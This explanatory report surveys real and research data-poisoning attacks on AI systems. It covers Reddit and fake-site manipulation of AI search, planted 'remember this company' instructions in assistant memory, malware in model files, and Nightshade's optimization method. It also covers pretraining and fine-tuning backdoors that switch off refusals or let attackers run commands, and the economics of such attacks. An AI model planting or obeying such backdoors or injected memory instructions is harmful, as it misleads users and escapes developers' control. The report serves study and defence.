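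Members of the Reddit group r/poisonai, which some reports shorten to r/poison, post absurd claims in the hope that AI systems will repeat them. The group started in January 2026 and had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). One running joke was that US Vice President JD Vance had died of rabies. One post claimed that Donald Trump had died of rabies on June 7, after a bite from Vance that was supposed to give Trump superpowers.

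A site that looked like a local news station published the story as fact. Later that month, DuckDuckGo's Search Assist, which writes short answers to search queries, told users that Trump had died of rabies. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026) records that the answer cited the fake news article and an unrelated ABC News report. In one published example, the user had asked when Trump died of rabies, a question that assumed the false claim. DuckDuckGo said someone had "deliberately tricked" the feature, and corrected the answer.

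The OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organization's incident monitor, attributes the answer to poisoned training data, but DuckDuckGo's help pages explain that Search Assist writes its answers from relevant content it finds on the web. The company could therefore fix the problem without retraining a model. Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* confirms that the answer soon disappeared.

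The group's posts might still enter training data, since AI companies value Reddit for its ordinary human conversation. Reddit has left the group alone because it considers the posts satire. But a model that trains on a few hundred posts about Trump's death will also train on a great many articles in which he is alive, and nobody has shown that the posts affected any model through training.

Companies have more practical reasons to manipulate what chatbots find. *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (Koebler, 2026) describes how sellers of peptides, which people buy as health supplements, spammed a Reddit group about "biohacking" to get favorable answers from chatbots. Attacks on these systems are usually "so much dumber than you think", according to a researcher interviewed in 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*.

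Crude methods can be expensive. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is my chatbot poisoned by disinformation?* describes a website that claimed to belong to a US think tank and aimed to make chatbots argue for Israel. It published more than half a million words in nine days, including 73 reports within two days. The Israeli government paid the advertising firm behind it nearly $1 million through subcontracts. A client with that much money could have hired people to compute poisons, but it got a large amount of ordinary text. The column's author expects such text to enter training data, where readers could no longer trace it to a source. That may happen, but the column gives no evidence that it has.

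Someone who wants to change a chatbot's answers has little reason to attack its training data while manipulating live search works this well. A false web page can change the answers overnight, and its author can check the result by asking the chatbot a question. Poisoned training data might have a more lasting effect, but the attacker couldn't check it as quickly.

### Planted memories and infected files

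Some companies have found a way to influence a chatbot for longer than a single search, which Microsoft described in *Manipulating AI memory for profit* (2026). Many websites have a "Summarize with AI" button, which opens the visitor's AI assistant with a request already filled in. Some of these requests also included an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saves this as a note about the user, it may read the note again months later and recommend the company. Over 60 days, Microsoft found more than 50 different requests of this kind from 31 companies. Free tools generate the links for these buttons, so a company only needs to know how to add a button to a web page.

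Microsoft calls this "AI Recommendation Poisoning", but it doesn't touch the training data. The note is ordinary text that the assistant reads along with the user's next question. It affects one user, who can stop it by deleting the note. It lasts longer than retrieval manipulation because the note stays after the company removes the button. Microsoft counted attempts but didn't measure how many recommendations changed.

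Attackers on model-sharing sites also tend not to poison training data. Anyone can upload a model to Hugging Face, the largest of these sites, including one with a learned backdoor, but the attackers whom security companies have caught there mostly used the simpler method of putting malicious code in the model file. Many model files use a format called pickle, which can contain program instructions as well as parameters, and a computer runs those instructions when it loads the file. In 2024 the security company JFrog reported about 100 malicious models on the site. One gave a stranger control of the victim's computer as soon as the victim loaded it. It connected to an address belonging to a Korean research network, so the person who uploaded it may have been a researcher running a test.

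JFrog called this a "silent backdoor", in the ordinary security sense of a hidden way into a computer. It didn't depend on anything the model had learned, so the same instructions would have worked in a file with random parameters. In 2025 another security company, ReversingLabs, found two more malicious models. Their makers had put their effort into avoiding the site's scanner rather than into the models, and got past it by compressing the files in an unusual format.

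Choosing malware over a learned backdoor makes sense for a criminal. Malware in a model file takes effect as soon as someone loads the file, and it can steal that person's passwords or data. An attacker who plants a learned backdoor has to wait for someone to put the model to use, then find a way to send it the trigger and profit from the wrong answer. But the comparison is uneven, because the scanners look for malicious instructions and would miss a learned backdoor in a model with no malware.

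### The cases compared

| Case | Aim | Access and knowledge | Cost | Did it reach training? | Known effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | Make a chatbot post abuse | A Twitter account | Spare time | Probably, in part | Microsoft took Tay offline |
| Gmail, 2017–18 | Get spam past the filter | Many accounts; knowing that reports train the filter | Mostly the accounts | Unknown | No published figure |
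| VirusTotal, 2020 | Unknown | Uploading files | A free tool | Probably | Wrong or doubtful labels; effect on detectors unknown |
| Fake clicks on Taobao | Promote a product | Hired clickers; knowing that shared clicks link products | Wages | Yes | Can link a weak product to a popular one |
| Poison Fountain, 2026 | Make models worse | A website | Almost nothing per site | Unknown | None measured |
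| Pravda network | Spread pro-Russian claims | Websites | Unknown | In Common Crawl, with signs of use in models | Effect on trained models unknown |
| Hot-dog contest, 2026 | Show a weakness | A personal website | 20 minutes | No sign of it | Two companies' chatbots fooled within 24 hours |
| r/poisonai, 2026 | Embarrass AI companies | A Reddit account | Spare time | No sign of it | One false answer, soon corrected |
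| Fake think tank, 2026 | Pro-Israel answers | A website | Nearly $1 million | Unknown | None measured |
| Planted memories, 2026 | Favor a company | A button on a web page | A free tool | No | Success rate unknown |
| Malware in model files | Control a computer | An account on a model-sharing site | Little | No | Runs when someone loads the file |

None of these attackers is known to have optimized a poison, and optimized poisons are hard to find outside research, except for those artists make with tools like Nightshade. But conspicuous attacks are more likely to appear in the table, as they are in surveys and incident records. The Gmail and VirusTotal attackers sent unusual numbers of reports or files, and the Pravda network published millions of articles. The people behind Poison Fountain, r/poisonai and the hot-dog contest publicly announced what they were doing.

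News coverage adds another bias by favoring recent stories about live search over real poisoning of either kind. A journalist can demonstrate retrieval manipulation by asking a chatbot a question and taking a screenshot, but showing that a claim came from training data takes far more work and often requires data that only the developer has. The table is good evidence that people use crude methods against working systems and that some make money from it, but it is much weaker evidence of how many attackers use other methods.

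## Has anyone outside research used optimized poisons?

Yes. The clearest examples come from artists who use Nightshade, a free program that alters a picture before they post it online. They don't need to understand the optimization to use it. An image generator that trains on enough of these pictures learns to draw the wrong thing. Ben Zhao's computer science lab at the University of Chicago released Nightshade in early 2024, when AI companies were training on art from the web and artists had no way to enforce opt-out requests. According to MediaNama (2024), the lab says its goal is to make training on unlicensed pictures so costly that companies would rather pay the artists, not to break models.

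### How Nightshade works

An image generator such as Stable Diffusion learns from captioned pictures. A feature extractor first turns each picture into a list of numbers (its features), and the generator learns which features go with which words.

The crude way to make an image generator draw a cat when a user asks for a dog is to post pictures of cats with captions about dogs. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) tested this method on four generators. With 1,000 mislabelled pictures, it worked more than 90% of the time. But a filter that checks whether captions fit their pictures caught 89% of the poisons.

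Nightshade hides the mismatch. To poison the word "dog", it works like this:

1. Collect pictures of dogs with their captions, find the 5,000 captions that a text model rates as closest to "dog", and pick some of them at random.
2. Ask a public image generator for photos of a cat, which produces very typical cats.
3. Take the real dog picture that belongs to each caption, pair it with one of the generated cats, and adjust the dog's pixels over 500 steps until the two pictures have similar features.

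In the last step, the program looks for the change $\delta$ that minimizes

$$\|F(x_t + \delta) - F(x^a)\|_2^2 + \alpha \cdot \max\big(\|\delta\|_{\text{LPIPS}} - p,\; 0\big)$$

Here $x_t$ is the dog picture, $x^a$ is the generated cat and $F$ is the feature extractor. The first term is small when the altered dog picture has nearly the same features as the cat. LPIPS measures how different two pictures look to a person. The second term penalizes any difference above the limit $p$, and the constant $\alpha$ sets the size of the penalty.

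A person looking at a Nightshade image sees a dog with a matching caption, while the generator trains on the features of a cat. Nightshade is related to feature collision, the method that produced the doctored dog. It targets a word instead of one photograph, so the poisoner doesn't need to know exactly what users will ask for. A generator poisoned on "dog" also got "a blue dog" and related words such as "puppy" wrong.

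About 100 of these pictures were enough to poison a concept, and 50 worked 70–80% of the time. The caption filter caught only 47% of the poisoned pictures, so plenty remained to carry out the attack.

Gradients don't seem to be the main reason Nightshade needs so few pictures. Ordinary pictures and captions vary a lot, so they push a model in slightly different directions during training. Nightshade chooses captions and cats that all push the same way. It doesn't use gradients until the third step, which disguises the result. When Shan and colleagues tried an older method that also computes pixel changes, they needed about 800 pictures, hardly fewer than with plain mislabelling.

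The figure of 100 also depends on how the researchers trained the models. Three of the four generators had finished their main training, and the researchers updated them with 100,000 new pictures, so 100 poisons made up about 0.1% of the new data. They trained the fourth from scratch on a million pictures, and the attack needed poisons equal to about 2% of the clean pictures related to the concept. If the same proportion held for LAION-Aesthetic, a public dataset of 600 million pictures, it would take about 5,600 poisons to corrupt "fantasy" and about 390,000 to corrupt "portrait".

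Shan and colleagues also ruined an entire image generator by poisoning 250 concepts with 100 pictures each. Those 25,000 pictures made up a fifth of the new training data if the team used its standard 100,000 clean pictures. Artists are unlikely to supply a fifth of what a large company trains on.

### How Glaze differs

Zhao's lab released the older method, Glaze, in March 2023 to protect individual artists' styles. Someone who wants to imitate an artist can fine-tune a public generator on 10 to 20 of that artist's pictures. Glaze alters the pictures so that the model learns a different style from them, for instance cubism from a realistic portrait. This works only if Glaze has altered most of the pictures the imitator uses.

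Glaze also fits the definition of an optimized poison, but it harms only people who try to copy the artist. Nightshade targets the large model that everyone uses, so its poisoned pictures have to work despite a far greater number of clean pictures from other people.

### How many people use them, and with what effect?

Nightshade was downloaded 250,000 times in its first five days. According to Chicago magazine's *The Great AI Art Heist* (2025), it had passed two million downloads by March 2025, and Glaze had passed five million. University of Chicago Magazine's *Poisoning the machine* later put Glaze at almost seven million. These figures don't show how many altered pictures are online, since one person may never use the program and another may run a whole portfolio through it.

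There is no well-documented case of Nightshade damaging a company's public image generator. The published results all come from models the researchers trained themselves. Even if many altered pictures are online, too few may have reached any one model, or its developer may have filtered them out.

Artists suing Stability AI and other companies wanted Zhao, their expert witness, to examine the companies' confidential datasets. *Stability AI defendants oppose Andersen's attempt to reverse ruling* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025) reports that a magistrate judge refused, partly because Zhao develops tools that attack the companies' models. Zhao had told the court that a model trained on enough altered pictures might draw a leather purse when someone asked for a cow. The judge took this as a description of what the tools do, but the ruling doesn't identify any commercial model that had made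 such a mistake.

### An unskilled user can carry out a sophisticated attack

According to DailyAI, an artist using Nightshade chooses some settings, confirms a tag that describes the picture and presses "Run". In the researchers' tests, the program took an average of 94 seconds per picture on a graphics processor.

The artist has about as little skill as the crude attackers in the previous section, knows nothing about the victim's model and doesn't knowingly compute anything. But the artist's program makes the poison using a surrogate model, a feature extractor and 500 rounds of optimization, which researchers automated so that the user only has to click a button. We therefore can't assume that an unskilled attacker's poison is crude.

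This affects how we should read the economic argument in "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients", because once someone gives away the software, the cheapest method that works may be one that computes gradients. Konstantin Berlin's remark that the tool is the expensive part fits Nightshade well, since a university lab paid to develop it and artists get it for free.

People with malicious motives can also download Nightshade. Best of SNO, a student journalism site, reports that Zhao acknowledges this risk, although an attacker would need thousands of poisoned pictures to do real damage to the more powerful models.

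Easy-to-use tools can also make crude poison. ShieldFont, a font for websites, shows readers the author's real words while the page's code contains substitutes for crawlers to collect. In ShieldFont's *Live demo*, the code of an essay about blogging includes the sentence "I have reviewed a public notebook for eleven years". Swapping words like this doesn't require computing gradients. An investigator has to look at the tool as well as its user to tell which kind of attack the person has carried out.

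### LightShed and other countermeasures

Nightshade and Glaze are public, so the people they are used against can run them too. Anyone can put clean pictures through the programs and get as many pairs of clean and altered pictures as they like. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) uses such pairs to learn what the alterations look like.

*Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) explains how LightShed works. A neural network estimates the alteration separately from the picture's content. LightShed then measures the entropy of that estimate, roughly how much information it contains. If the entropy is above a threshold, LightShed classifies the picture as altered and subtracts the estimate from it. This works because the alterations are more regular than the pictures themselves.

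In tests, LightShed detected 99.98% of Nightshade's pictures and raised no false alarms on clean ones, though a developer with billions of pictures could tolerate a few. It did much better than the filters Shan and colleagues tried, none of which had learned from Nightshade's own output. Nightshade's pictures share the kind of signature that Berlin said an attack tool must avoid, and defenders could learn that signature because the tool is public.

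Some fairly crude countermeasures defeat optimized changes without needing examples of images the tool has altered. Noisy Upscaling, which targets protections against style copying, adds random noise to a picture and has an ordinary image model redraw it. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) shows that general-purpose image models can also remove protections without anyone training a special detector.

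Shan and colleagues had answered the objection about detection before LightShed appeared. They argued that artists still get what they want if developers detect and discard Nightshade's pictures, because nobody trains on their work, and that any filter would have to process millions or billions of pictures. LightShed weakens the first argument because it can remove the poison as well as detect it, which lets developers train on the artist's work. Filtering that many pictures is still a burden, but it probably costs far less than training a large model.

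Foerster and colleagues say they want to help artists get better protection. Sadeghi, one of the researchers, told the University of Cambridge that the work was a chance to "co-evolve defenses". Zhao's lab updates its tools, and the University of Chicago's *Glaze and Nightshade* site lists changes in Glaze 2.1 to resist a new attack. But an update can't help pictures that somebody has already copied. An artist has to choose an alteration when posting a picture, and a developer can then wait years for a better way to remove it.

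The lab is also working on a different kind of poison, called Hemlock. Developers often replace web captions with new ones written by a program. Hemlock is meant to make that program describe pictures wrongly, so that the training data is mislabeled. The lab announced plans in 2025 to release it, according to Stability AI's court filing.

### The allegation against Kaspersky

If a disputed 2015 report is true, a company with expert staff was crafting poison years before Nightshade. *Russian antivirus firm faked malware to harm rivals* (Menn, 2015), a Reuters investigation, cited two anonymous former employees of the Moscow security company Kaspersky Lab, who said it had secretly tricked competitors' antivirus programs, including those of Microsoft, AVG and Avast, into treating harmless files as malware. Some customers' computers then deleted or disabled important files. The former employees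 said that co-founder Eugene Kaspersky ordered some of the attacks, partly to punish smaller rivals for copying the company's work. They said the campaign peaked between 2009 and 2013 (Allen, *Kaspersky Faked Malware to Harm Rivals*).

The alleged method required detailed knowledge of how competitors' programs recognized malware. According to TagTeam's *Report claims Kaspersky faked malware to trip up competitors’ products*, staff got this knowledge by taking the programs apart. They then made bad files with the same signatures as common, harmless ones. A competitor that added such a signature to its malware list would also start to block the harmless file.

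Kaspersky Lab denied ever running such a campaign and called such actions unethical, CIO Dive reported. Eugene Kaspersky said there was no evidence for the story and, according to Krebs on Security (2015), that the company had itself been a victim of such attacks. The head of Dr.Web, a Russian competitor, gave Krebs a milder account, in which both firms had experimented with ways to expose companies that blindly copied other firms' malware reports. Such experiments would explain some crafted files without a campaign to cause harm. The companies named as targets had previously said that somebody was trying to cause false alarms but, according to Slashdot's *Former Employees Accuse Kaspersky Lab of Faking Malware*, they declined to comment on who was responsible.

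Even if the former employees were right, the case may not count as data poisoning in the strict sense. Adding a signature to a list isn't the same as training a model, and the reports don't mention gradients. But the method resembles feature collision, because the attacker makes one file look like another to the detector while the two remain different. If the allegations are true, the case would also show that real attackers sometimes have the detailed knowledge that critics consider unrealistic. An antivirus company employs people who take software apart, and it can install a competitor's product on its own computers. An outsider can't examine a model this way if it runs only on the developer's servers.

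### Other cases

No other use of optimized training-data poison outside research appears to have been confirmed as of late 2026. The art project Shadowgrams comes close. It posts photographs on Instagram with patches computed to change how CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, interprets them. This is evasion rather than poisoning, and there is no evidence that the pictures have changed what any model learned.

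## How well does crude poisoning work, and what does optimization add?

Attackers have little reason to compute a poison if a crude one already works. In the largest test of crude poison on language models, Souly and colleagues hid documents containing a trigger phrase and random gibberish in the training data to see whether bigger models need more poison. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. Bigger models train on more data, so under that assumption the attack gets harder as models grow.

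They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The standard amount of training data was 20 tokens per parameter (a token is a word or part of a word), though some of the smaller models got half or twice as much. Each model's data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents.

At every model size, 250 documents were enough for the attack to work, but 100 were not. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the standard training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Poisoning 0.1% of the largest model's data would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length.

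They measured success by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. In every model trained on 250 or more poisoned documents, adding the trigger to a prompt raised the output's perplexity by more than 200, and a rise of 50 already means noticeably worse text. According to the AI company Anthropic, whose staff took part in the study, the rise with 250 documents was about 240 for the smallest model and at least 400 for the larger ones. So the larger models were, if anything, easier to poison. One likely reason is that larger models learn more from each example. Another is that the clean data almost never contains the trigger, so adding more of it does little to counteract the poison.

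Souly and colleagues also tested a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. To save money, they took a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and continued training it on data containing 0.1% to 5% poison. Success again depended on how many poisons the model had seen, regardless of their share of the data. The attack needed more poisons when many of them arrived in the same batch, the group of examples a model processes before each update. The researchers suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data to learn the backdoor.

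### From gibberish to harm

Most attackers would have little use for a model that talks nonsense after a rare phrase, but the fine-tuning experiments came closer to what an attacker would want. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples the attack needed changed little when they varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They found the same pattern with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, and the models still refused harmful requests that lacked the trigger.

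However, for each poisoned example, the training set also contained a harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal. The model learns from these pairs to comply with harmful requests only when the trigger is present. An attacker who can add only poisoned examples depends on the developer to supply enough refusals.

It's less clear whether a backdoor planted in pretraining, the main stage in which a model learns from web text, would still work in a finished chatbot. Developers train a model further before they release it, and Souly and colleagues didn't test their pretraining backdoors against a realistic version of that further training. When they continued training the German-switching models on clean data, the backdoor slowly weakened, and how fast it did so depended on how the poison had been mixed in. They describe earlier evidence as inconclusive. Anthropic adds that previous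 work found it harder to plant backdoors that insert flaws in code or bypass safety rules than ones that produce gibberish.

The largest model in the study is also small by current standards. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* tested 24 language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that the larger ones picked up harmful behaviour from poisoned data more readily, which gives some reason to expect that size won't protect a model. But those experiments used fine-tuning, where the model sees far fewer clean examples.

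### False medical claims

Changing what a model says about an ordinary subject is a different task from planting a secret phrase. Alber, Yang and colleagues tried the first task in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Nature Medicine, 2025). They used a commercial chatbot to write 2,000 articles containing false claims about vaccines for $5. The articles replaced one million of the 100 billion tokens in a model's training data, or 0.001%.

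The poisoned model produced 4.8% more harmful content than one trained on clean data. It did as well as the clean model on the usual tests of medical knowledge, so a developer who relied on those tests wouldn't have noticed the problem. Someone interviewed by Fortune (2025) similarly said of backdoors that a "handicapped" model is harder to spot than one that stops responding.

This poison made up about six times as large a share of the training data as the 250 documents did for the 13-billion-parameter model, but its effect was much weaker. The two studies measured different things, but the gap makes sense because training data contains a lot of accurate text about vaccines and almost nothing about a made-up trigger. Alber and colleagues assumed that a larger training set would need proportionally more poison, and estimated that 40,000 articles, costing less than $100 in total, would be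 enough for a model trained on two trillion tokens. The figure of 250 documents is therefore not an estimate of how many it takes to spread a lie about vaccines.

The $5 paid only for writing the articles. The researchers put them into their own copy of the training data, so the study doesn't show what it would cost to get 2,000 false articles past a developer's filters.

### Backdoored models for under $100

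In July 2026 the security researcher Katie Paxton-Fear poisoned an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download. *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* (Priyadarshini, 2026) reports that the test cost less than $100 and took about an hour. ThreatCluster, a site that summarizes security news, reports that she used ten training examples and that the backdoor could let an attacker run commands on a victim's computer.

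Red Hat (2026), a software company, reproduced a similar attack. It generated 270 training examples with a script and trained on them for about six minutes on a consumer graphics card. This produced a 35-megabyte adapter, a small file that changes how an existing model behaves, for a model with half a billion parameters. Microsoft researchers warn in *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) that poisoned datasets and poisoned models can both make coding agents, which write and run software for users, carry out an attacker's commands.

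The ten examples used in fine-tuning and the 250 documents used in pretraining aren't comparable. An attacker who fine-tunes a model decides what goes into the training, how often the model sees it and when to stop, so they don't need to keep the number of poisoned examples small. The attacker in the pretraining experiments controls only a few documents among millions.

The difficult part of an attack like Paxton-Fear's is getting people to use the altered model. The flyingpenguin blog post *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* points out that a malicious fine-tune is a new file with a new digital fingerprint, so people who insist on the original release are safe. This doesn't help someone who downloads a stranger's fine-tune for a particular job, because there is no trusted original to compare it with. The post replies to *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain*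 (2026), in which the security company Semgrep argues that users can't reliably detect backdoors in models they download. Semgrep also writes that there is no public evidence of anyone deliberately poisoning a widely used open model.

### What access costs

Anthropic argues that the main obstacle for attackers is getting any document into the training data at all, not getting in a large number of them. An attacker who could guarantee that one web page would be included could always make that page longer.

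Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) had examined that obstacle in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. They estimated that an attacker could tamper with 0.01% of LAION-400M for $60, or 0.15 cents per picture. The attacker buys expired domains that hosted pictures in the dataset and puts up new pictures, which inherit the old captions.

Their other attack targets Wikipedia. Many developers train on snapshots of the site, which are taken on a predictable schedule. If an attacker edits a page just before a snapshot, the edit will be included even if volunteers undo it an hour later. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text this way, or about 0.27% of Dolma, a public dataset for training language models. That is well over a thousand times the poisoned share of the training data for their 13-billion-parameter model.

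These prices date from before the researchers warned the datasets' maintainers. The researchers recommended publishing a cryptographic hash (a short code that changes if the picture does) with each address, so that a downloader can reject a swapped picture. Maintainers added such checks to six of the ten datasets examined, and the researchers wrote the same feature for a popular download program. They also warned Wikipedia.

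Hashes make the $60 attack much harder on any dataset that uses them, provided people turn the check on. One reason to leave it off is that it also rejects pictures that a website has innocently resized or compressed. Hashes can't catch poison that was already on the page when somebody compiled the list, and they don't help a developer who collects fresh text from the web. Someone who plants 250 documents on ordinary websites only has to get past whatever filters the developer uses.

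### Optimized attacks under realistic limits

Crude attacks have done better than many people expected, and some optimized ones have done worse. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2021), Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues rebuilt four published attacks on image classifiers. They first copied each attack's original test conditions, then changed one thing at a time. The table shows three of the attacks.

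| Attack | Success in the original conditions | Change | Success after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92% | Victim randomly crops and flips the pictures | 51% |
| Convex polytope (several poisons whose features surround the target's) | 88% | Victim randomly crops and flips the pictures | 19% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69% | Victim uses a ResNet-18 instead of an older design | As low as 18% |

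Cropping, flipping and the ResNet-18 were all standard practice rather than defences, and the attacks had done well partly because their inventors tested them on unusual training setups. All four attacks also became weaker when Schwarzschild and colleagues limited how much each pixel could change. The attacks were supposed to leave pictures looking normal, but some of the original poisons had been visibly altered, including a cat that was no longer recognizable.

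Optimizing against the wrong victim wastes much of the effort. Gradient matching, which allows for cropping and flipping, remains much more effective. The results include no crude attack, so they don't show whether one would have done better.

Realistic limits weaken optimized attacks even more in federated learning, where many devices, such as phones, train one model together. Each device trains on its own data and sends the resulting model changes to a server, which averages them. An attacker who controls some of the devices can poison their data or send false changes directly, and researchers have designed methods to compute the most damaging changes.

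Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2022) questioned these attacks in *Back to the Drawing Board*, because much of the earlier work had let the attacker control a large share of the devices. In a system with ten million phones, controlling 10% would mean hacking a million of them. They argued that 0.1% or less was realistic, and found that at that level the model was highly robust with simple defences that need little computation, even against new attacks they had optimized themselves.

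As a rough example, suppose the server picks 50 phones at random for each round of training. If the attacker controls 0.1% of the phones, one of them will take part in about one round in 20. If the server also limits the size of the change each phone can send, the attacker's phone has about as much influence as each of the 49 honest ones, and only in that round. Choosing the best possible direction for such a small change gains the attacker very little.

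Updates from phones the attacker doesn't control pull the shared model back towards good answers in every round. Clean text doesn't counteract a backdoor with a rare trigger in this way.

### What optimization adds

Few studies directly compare crude and optimized poison at the same budget, and most of those are small. Results from crude attacks alone still show where optimization could help. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) tested two crude attacks on three simple classifiers, using 8,000 training pictures of handwritten digits and 8,000 of clothing.

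The backdoor was a white square, three pixels wide, stamped in the corner of some training pictures, and those pictures' labels were changed. With 5% of the pictures stamped, the classifiers gave the attacker's answer on at least 96.7% of stamped test pictures. An optimized trigger could hardly raise that figure, so it could only achieve the same result with fewer pictures or a less obvious mark.

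The other attack gave random wrong labels to some of the pictures and did much less damage. With 20% of the labels wrong, the worst-affected classifier lost about 7 percentage points of accuracy on digits, and the random forest lost less than one point on either dataset. Optimization could make a real difference here. In the digit test by Muñoz-González and colleagues, optimized poisons raised a linear classifier's error far more than random wrong labels did at the same budget. However, the test covered only this simple model and gave the attacker the victim's own training data.

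Optimization also helps an attacker who can't change labels. If someone stamps a white square on pictures of dogs and the label stays "dog", the classifier learns little about the square, because it can already recognize the dogs. In the clean-label backdoor that Schwarzschild and colleagues tested, the attacker first computes changes to each picture that make the dog hard for a classifier to recognize, so the square becomes the easiest clue to the label. The attack worked 86% of the time in its original conditions, with 500 poisoned pictures (1% of the training set).

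Optimization can also help poisoned pictures get past filters. In the Nightshade tests, a filter caught 89% of the plainly mislabelled pictures and 47% of the optimized ones. To get a given number of pictures past that filter, an attacker must therefore post about nine times as many if they are mislabelled and about twice as many if they are optimized. Without the filter, the crude attack needed roughly ten times as many pictures as Nightshade (1,000 against 100). The filter would raise that ratio to almost 50, assuming the surviving pictures work as well as before.

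The easiest way to look for poisoned text is to search for the trigger phrase. *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (Wallace, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) used gradients to compute poisoned examples that don't contain it. The paper added 50 of these to the training data of a model that judges whether a text is positive or negative. The model then often rated texts that mentioned James Bond as positive. None of the 50 examples contained the name, so someone who noticed the problem could not have found them by searching the data for "James Bond".

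*Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to pretraining. Souly and colleagues say it uses gradients to teach a language model a response to a particular prompt when neither appears in the training data, and they warn that developers can't rely on filtering alone to rule out backdoors. Their own poisoned documents would be much easier to remove, since each contains the trigger and several hundred random tokens, but they didn't test whether the documents would get through a developer's quality filters. Crude poison can also look like ordinary text, as the false vaccine articles did, and those were made without gradients.

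### When optimization pays for itself

Whether an attacker should optimize depends largely on what it costs to insert each item. Suppose that a crude attack needs $n_c$ items and no preparation, while an optimized one needs $n_o$ items and preparation costing $F$. If inserting an item costs $p$, the two attacks cost the same when

$$n_c\,p = F + n_o\,p, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{F}{n_c - n_o}$$

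Optimizing is cheaper when the price per poisoned item is above the break-even price, which is the cost of preparation divided by the number of items saved. In an invented example, a crude attack needs 250 items and an optimized one needs 50, but the optimized attack also requires $20,000 to hire an expert and build the software. Optimizing saves 200 items, so the break-even price is $100 per item. If someone publishes a tool that cuts the preparation cost to $200, the break-even price falls to $1.

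| Cost of inserting one item | Crude attack | Optimized, $20,000 preparation | Optimized, $200 preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 cents | $0.38 | $20,000 | $200 |
| $1 | $250 | $20,050 | $250 |
| $100 | $25,000 | $25,000 | $5,200 |
| $1,000 | $250,000 | $70,000 | $50,200 |

The top row uses the 2023 price of a picture in LAION-400M. At that price, an attacker who wants to save money would not optimize, even with the cheaper tool. This fits the known attacks on real systems, which mostly used accounts and websites that cost the attackers little. A price of $100 or more is plausible if each item requires a bribe, a hacked account or the risk of losing a job.

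A filter lowers the price per item at which optimization breaks even. If the filter in this example catches the same shares of poison as in the Nightshade tests, the crude attacker has to submit about 2,270 items and the optimizing attacker about 94. With $20,000 of preparation, optimizing is then less expensive if each item costs more than about $9. Filtering may therefore push some attackers towards optimization, although it also makes both attacks more expensive.

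Some attackers can't insert more examples at any price. A contractor who has time to write only 60 training examples before the job ends can't insert the 250 that the crude attack in this example needs, but can still carry out the optimized one. An attacker who can reuse the same preparation against many victims can also divide its cost among them. This works less well for a poison that has to be computed again for every target than for a general tool.

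The critics are therefore right that an attacker gains little from optimizing poison with gradients where access is easy and nobody filters carefully. Studies that consider only optimized poison miss the attacks that most people could carry out. This doesn't make poisoning a minor threat, because far more people could create a backdoor that takes 250 documents and no expertise than one that takes a specialist and a surrogate model. Developers are protected from the simpler backdoor by the difficulty of getting those documents into the training data and making the backdoor survive later training.

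## Why study attackers stronger than those seen so far?

If crude poisoning often gets attackers more for their effort, a critic can fairly ask why researchers keep writing about attackers who know the victim's training data, model and defences, when no confirmed attacker outside research fits that description. Researchers who do worst-case analysis have several answers, and some hold even if no such attacker ever appears.

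### Planning for an attacker who knows everything

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns how it works. Only the key, a short secret, should need protection. Armies lose equipment and clerks take bribes, and a key is much easier to replace than a whole system. Cryptographers still follow Kerckhoffs's principle. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, apply a similar idea, which they call "security by design", to poisoning. Their attacker knows the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure. They admit that a real attacker might not know all this, but they want defences that would hold even against one who did.

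The reasoning behind this is short. Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the set of all poisons that an attacker is able to insert, and let $H(P)$ be the harm that poison $P$ does. Suppose a defender can prove that

$$\max_{P \in \mathcal{A}} H(P) \le B$$

Then no poison in the set does more harm than $B$. An attacker with perfect knowledge can find the worst one, and an attacker who knows less has to pick from the same set. The bound also covers crude poison and honest mistakes.

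A certified defence is one that comes with a proof of this kind. The classifier of single numbers, used earlier to explain optimized poison, gives a simple example. With its filter in place, one extra point labelled A can raise the threshold from 2.0 to at most 2.15, whoever chooses the point.

For neural networks, some certified defences use voting. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) lists a 2020 method by Levine and Feizi among the existing defences. It works like this:

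1. Sort the training examples into, say, 250 groups, using a fixed rule that looks only at the example itself.
2. Train a separate model on each group.
3. Let the models vote on each new input.

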